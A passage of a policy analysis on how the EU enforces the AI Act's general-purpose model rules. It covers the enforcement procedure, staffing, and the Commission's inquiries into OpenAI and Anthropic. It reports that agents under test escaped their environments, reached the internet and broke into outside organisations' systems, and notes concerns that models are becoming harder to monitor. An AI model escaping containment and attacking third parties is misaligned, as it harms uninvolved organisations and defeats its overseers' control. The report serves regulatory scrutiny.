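The duties in Articles 53 and 55 applied from 2 August 2025. Developers also had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model had passed, or would pass, the computing threshold for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute describes the following year as an adjustment period, in which the Commission could not yet use its supervisory powers. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

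Meanwhile, the AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with developers about how the developers assess and reduce risks. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers had signed the code and were implementing it. The Commission's assessment includes no example of a company changing a practice after a dialogue.

The AI Office set up the signatories' taskforce in February 2026 to help companies apply the code consistently (*GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, 2026). The Commission also published a form for reporting serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, a company that fears a fine may wait for legal advice before telling anyone that a model has caused harm.

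The European Commission promised to trust signatories more because they are open about what they do, which leaves officials less to find out. It said companies outside the code could also expect more requests for access to their models and questions about later modifications.

### What outsiders can compare with the code

Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matches the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such an account gives officials specific claims to check, but a company's description of its own practices is weak evidence that it follows them.

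Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* compares what several developers published before enforcement began. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had published detailed templates, while leading commercial developers described their data only in broad terms. The comparison, which gives no scores, suggests that large developers disclose little when they can avoid it. Because it concerns the public summary of training content, which the Act requires but the code does not cover, it does not show whether developers keep their commitments under the code.

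Mündges and Park had hundreds of pages of public reports for their study of the platforms, but signatories of the AI code send most of what they write only to the AI Office. A researcher scoring companies against the code itself can therefore establish that a company has a policy on outside testing, but perhaps not how long the testers had or which version of the model they received. A low score could mean that a company's safety work is poor or only that it publishes little about it.

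### The steps from a question to a fine

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Act contains its powers, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, sets out much of the procedure. A case that goes all the way to a fine could proceed as follows:

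1. AI Office staff raise their doubts with the company in a compliance dialogue.
2. The Commission formally requests documents or other information.
3. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission evaluates the model or appoints independent experts to do so.
4. The Commission asks the company to comply with a duty, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.
5. The Commission opens proceedings that may lead to a fine.
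6. The Commission sends its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence.
7. The Commission fines the company or closes the case.

The Commission does not have to go through every step. For example, it can open proceedings without first evaluating the model. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law.

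A company can also be fined at the second step without having done anything unsafe. Refusing a request for information is enough (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and so is supplying misleading information. These cases are much easier to prove than a failure to reduce systemic risk, because the Commission needs only its own request and the company's answer.

The third step lets officials check what companies tell them. The Commission can demand the same access as a company's employees, including the source code and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It can have the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests officials run. Officials could then repeat one of the company's tests or run one that it left out.

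The experts must be independent of AI developers. To assess this, the Commission considers any contracts they have had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. A past contract does not automatically exclude an expert, which is probably unavoidable because so few people know how to test advanced models.

A company may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding by decision. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. TikTok and Meta made similar settlements under the DSA, so a voluntary promise in the AI code could become binding in the same way.

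The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. For conduct that ended in July 2026, the last possible date for a fine is July 2036, not counting time spent in court.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In August the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The code has never had that many signatories, so some of the requests must have gone to companies that had not signed it.

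On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the first requests to the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that developers of the most advanced models had received the requests. They covered security (including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

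That summer, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had reached the internet and broken into outside systems, belonging to Hugging Face in OpenAI's case and to three organisations in Anthropic's. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' original report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests came within about three months of the first disclosure, even though both companies had signed the code.

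According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked for more details in November, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that they could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found a breach, and it could still close the case without a fine.

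### What each side could argue from the code

The duties in Article 55 on risk assessment, security and incident reporting could all matter here. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the safety chapter, so the Commission also has a detailed description of how both companies said they would meet these duties.

The Commission's best argument from the code probably concerns risk assessment. Signatories must always examine the risks of loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks, and an agent that escapes a test and attacks a third party's server involves both. The rule that risks must be acceptable also applies while a company develops or uses a model, so it covers internal work. Officials could ask for the safety framework and check whether the company had considered that an agent might escape and what safety margin it had allowed. If the framework did not mention the possibility, the company would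 find it hard to argue that it had not been told to examine such risks.

The companies could answer that neither the Act nor the code guarantees that nothing will go wrong. Developers run dangerous tests to learn what a model can do before releasing it to customers, and a regulator that punishes every accident may discourage testing. This defence would be convincing if a company's records showed that it had checked its test environment carefully and that the failure was hard to foresee, but much weaker if the same kind of failure happened twice.

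On security, the companies have a better argument from the wording of Article 55. It requires them to protect the model and its hardware, which mainly means preventing theft, whereas these incidents concern other people's computers. The Commission could reply that the drafters also had threats from the model in mind, because the code's incident rules treat a model copying itself out of secure storage as a serious breach. But that example still concerns losing control of the model's files, and it does not clearly extend to an attack on someone else's server.

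The dispute over incident reporting may depend on dates. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it was reportable under the Act. The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Those are the dates of the public statements. To decide whether OpenAI met the deadline, the Commission would need to know when OpenAI's staff first connected the attack to their own test.

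If a company broke any of the code's commitments, the Commission would still have to prove a breach of the Act itself. A company that kept all the commitments could cite the Commission's finding that the code is adequate.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The company could therefore also argue that the Commission may not punish conduct from before it had that power. The Commission could look for a failure that continued into August, such as an inadequate safety framework that OpenAI had not corrected. The new procedural regulation sets a time limit for fines but has no rule on conduct from the transition year.

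### Does the Act apply to a test?

The more basic dispute is whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. According to Bot Mutiny, the lawyer Barry Scannell of William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

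An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's argument fits the ordinary meaning of the words better. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to someone, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by breaking into its servers. The official's test also makes the law depend on luck, because two companies could run the same careless experiment and only the one whose agent happened to reach a server with European customers would come under the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside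 the laboratory, which poorly describes an accidental escape.

The Commission has a more promising argument if the model was already on the EU market. OpenAI's agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI already had to assess and reduce its risks, and a later experiment with it was not research "prior to" its release. The same would apply to Anthropic if it was testing a model already on the EU market.

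The unreleased model is the harder case, and according to OpenAI's technical report it had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. Recital 97 allows this reading, because it exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. A model that the company is only testing would probably be exempt unless the test harms someone, but one that writes much of the code for the company's next product might not be.

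The code cannot settle this question. Signatories promised to assess risks during development, but the independent experts who wrote that promise had no power to extend the Act. A company could therefore break the code during development without breaking the law. If the Commission loses this argument, following the parts of the code that apply before release will be largely voluntary, at least until the model is released.

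Stanciuc reports a narrower theory from people familiar with the case, who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This theory judges the company by what it did before the escape, which is fairer than judging it by where the agent ended up. But the Commission would still have to explain why the exemption does not cover that research. Bastians and Herbosch warn that even if OpenAI's incident was reportable, future ones may not be.

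### Forty people and the companies' own reports

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. The two counts may have been made on different dates or in different ways, but both suggest a team of about forty.

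That is little more than one person for each company that received a request in August. The ratio is better for the most dangerous models, since the chairs of the code expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under the safety chapter. But each of those companies can release several models a year and must keep a long report on each one up to date. Two formal investigations would need the same specialists at the same time.

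The Scientific Panel has 60 members, most of them academics, and can vote by simple majority to formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It also has separate reporting channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The chairs had recommended a channel of this kind when they finished the code.

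These sources matter because most of what the AI Office knows comes from the developers. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Bot Mutiny reports that the panel's experts warned that leading companies were building more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents may go unreported. OpenAI's breach became public because the victim noticed it. An organisation with weaker defences might not have noticed, and the Office would have had to rely on the developer to find and report the breach.

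The AI Act also has no counterpart to the DSA's yearly audit, which takes place whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The AI code requires outside evaluators for many new models, but they test the model, not the company's compliance. An auditor with a list of commitments would notice that the company had missed its six-monthly update to the AI Office, or that its risk officer also ran product development, but virologists checking whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus would not.

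An audit doesn't guarantee compliance, since platforms choose and pay their auditors, and the first DSA audits did not fix some well-known problems. The Commission's right to inspect a model's weights and run its own tests could reveal more than an audit. But the Commission decides when to use this power, and with about forty specialists it will probably do so only after something has gone wrong. A yearly audit would be more useful for routine commitments, which nobody has much reason to check until after an accident.

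In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, published an open letter asking EU leaders for full enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

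The Commission says it is already enforcing the rules. In Dublin in October, Virkkunen said it was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. The Commission also says that the AI Office had built the structures and skills it needs before August, and that compliance dialogues remain its first choice. These dialogues do not meet the demand for verification, because they depend on what the company chooses to tell officials. In early December, the Commission said it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information, so it had not yet used its power to test their models itself.
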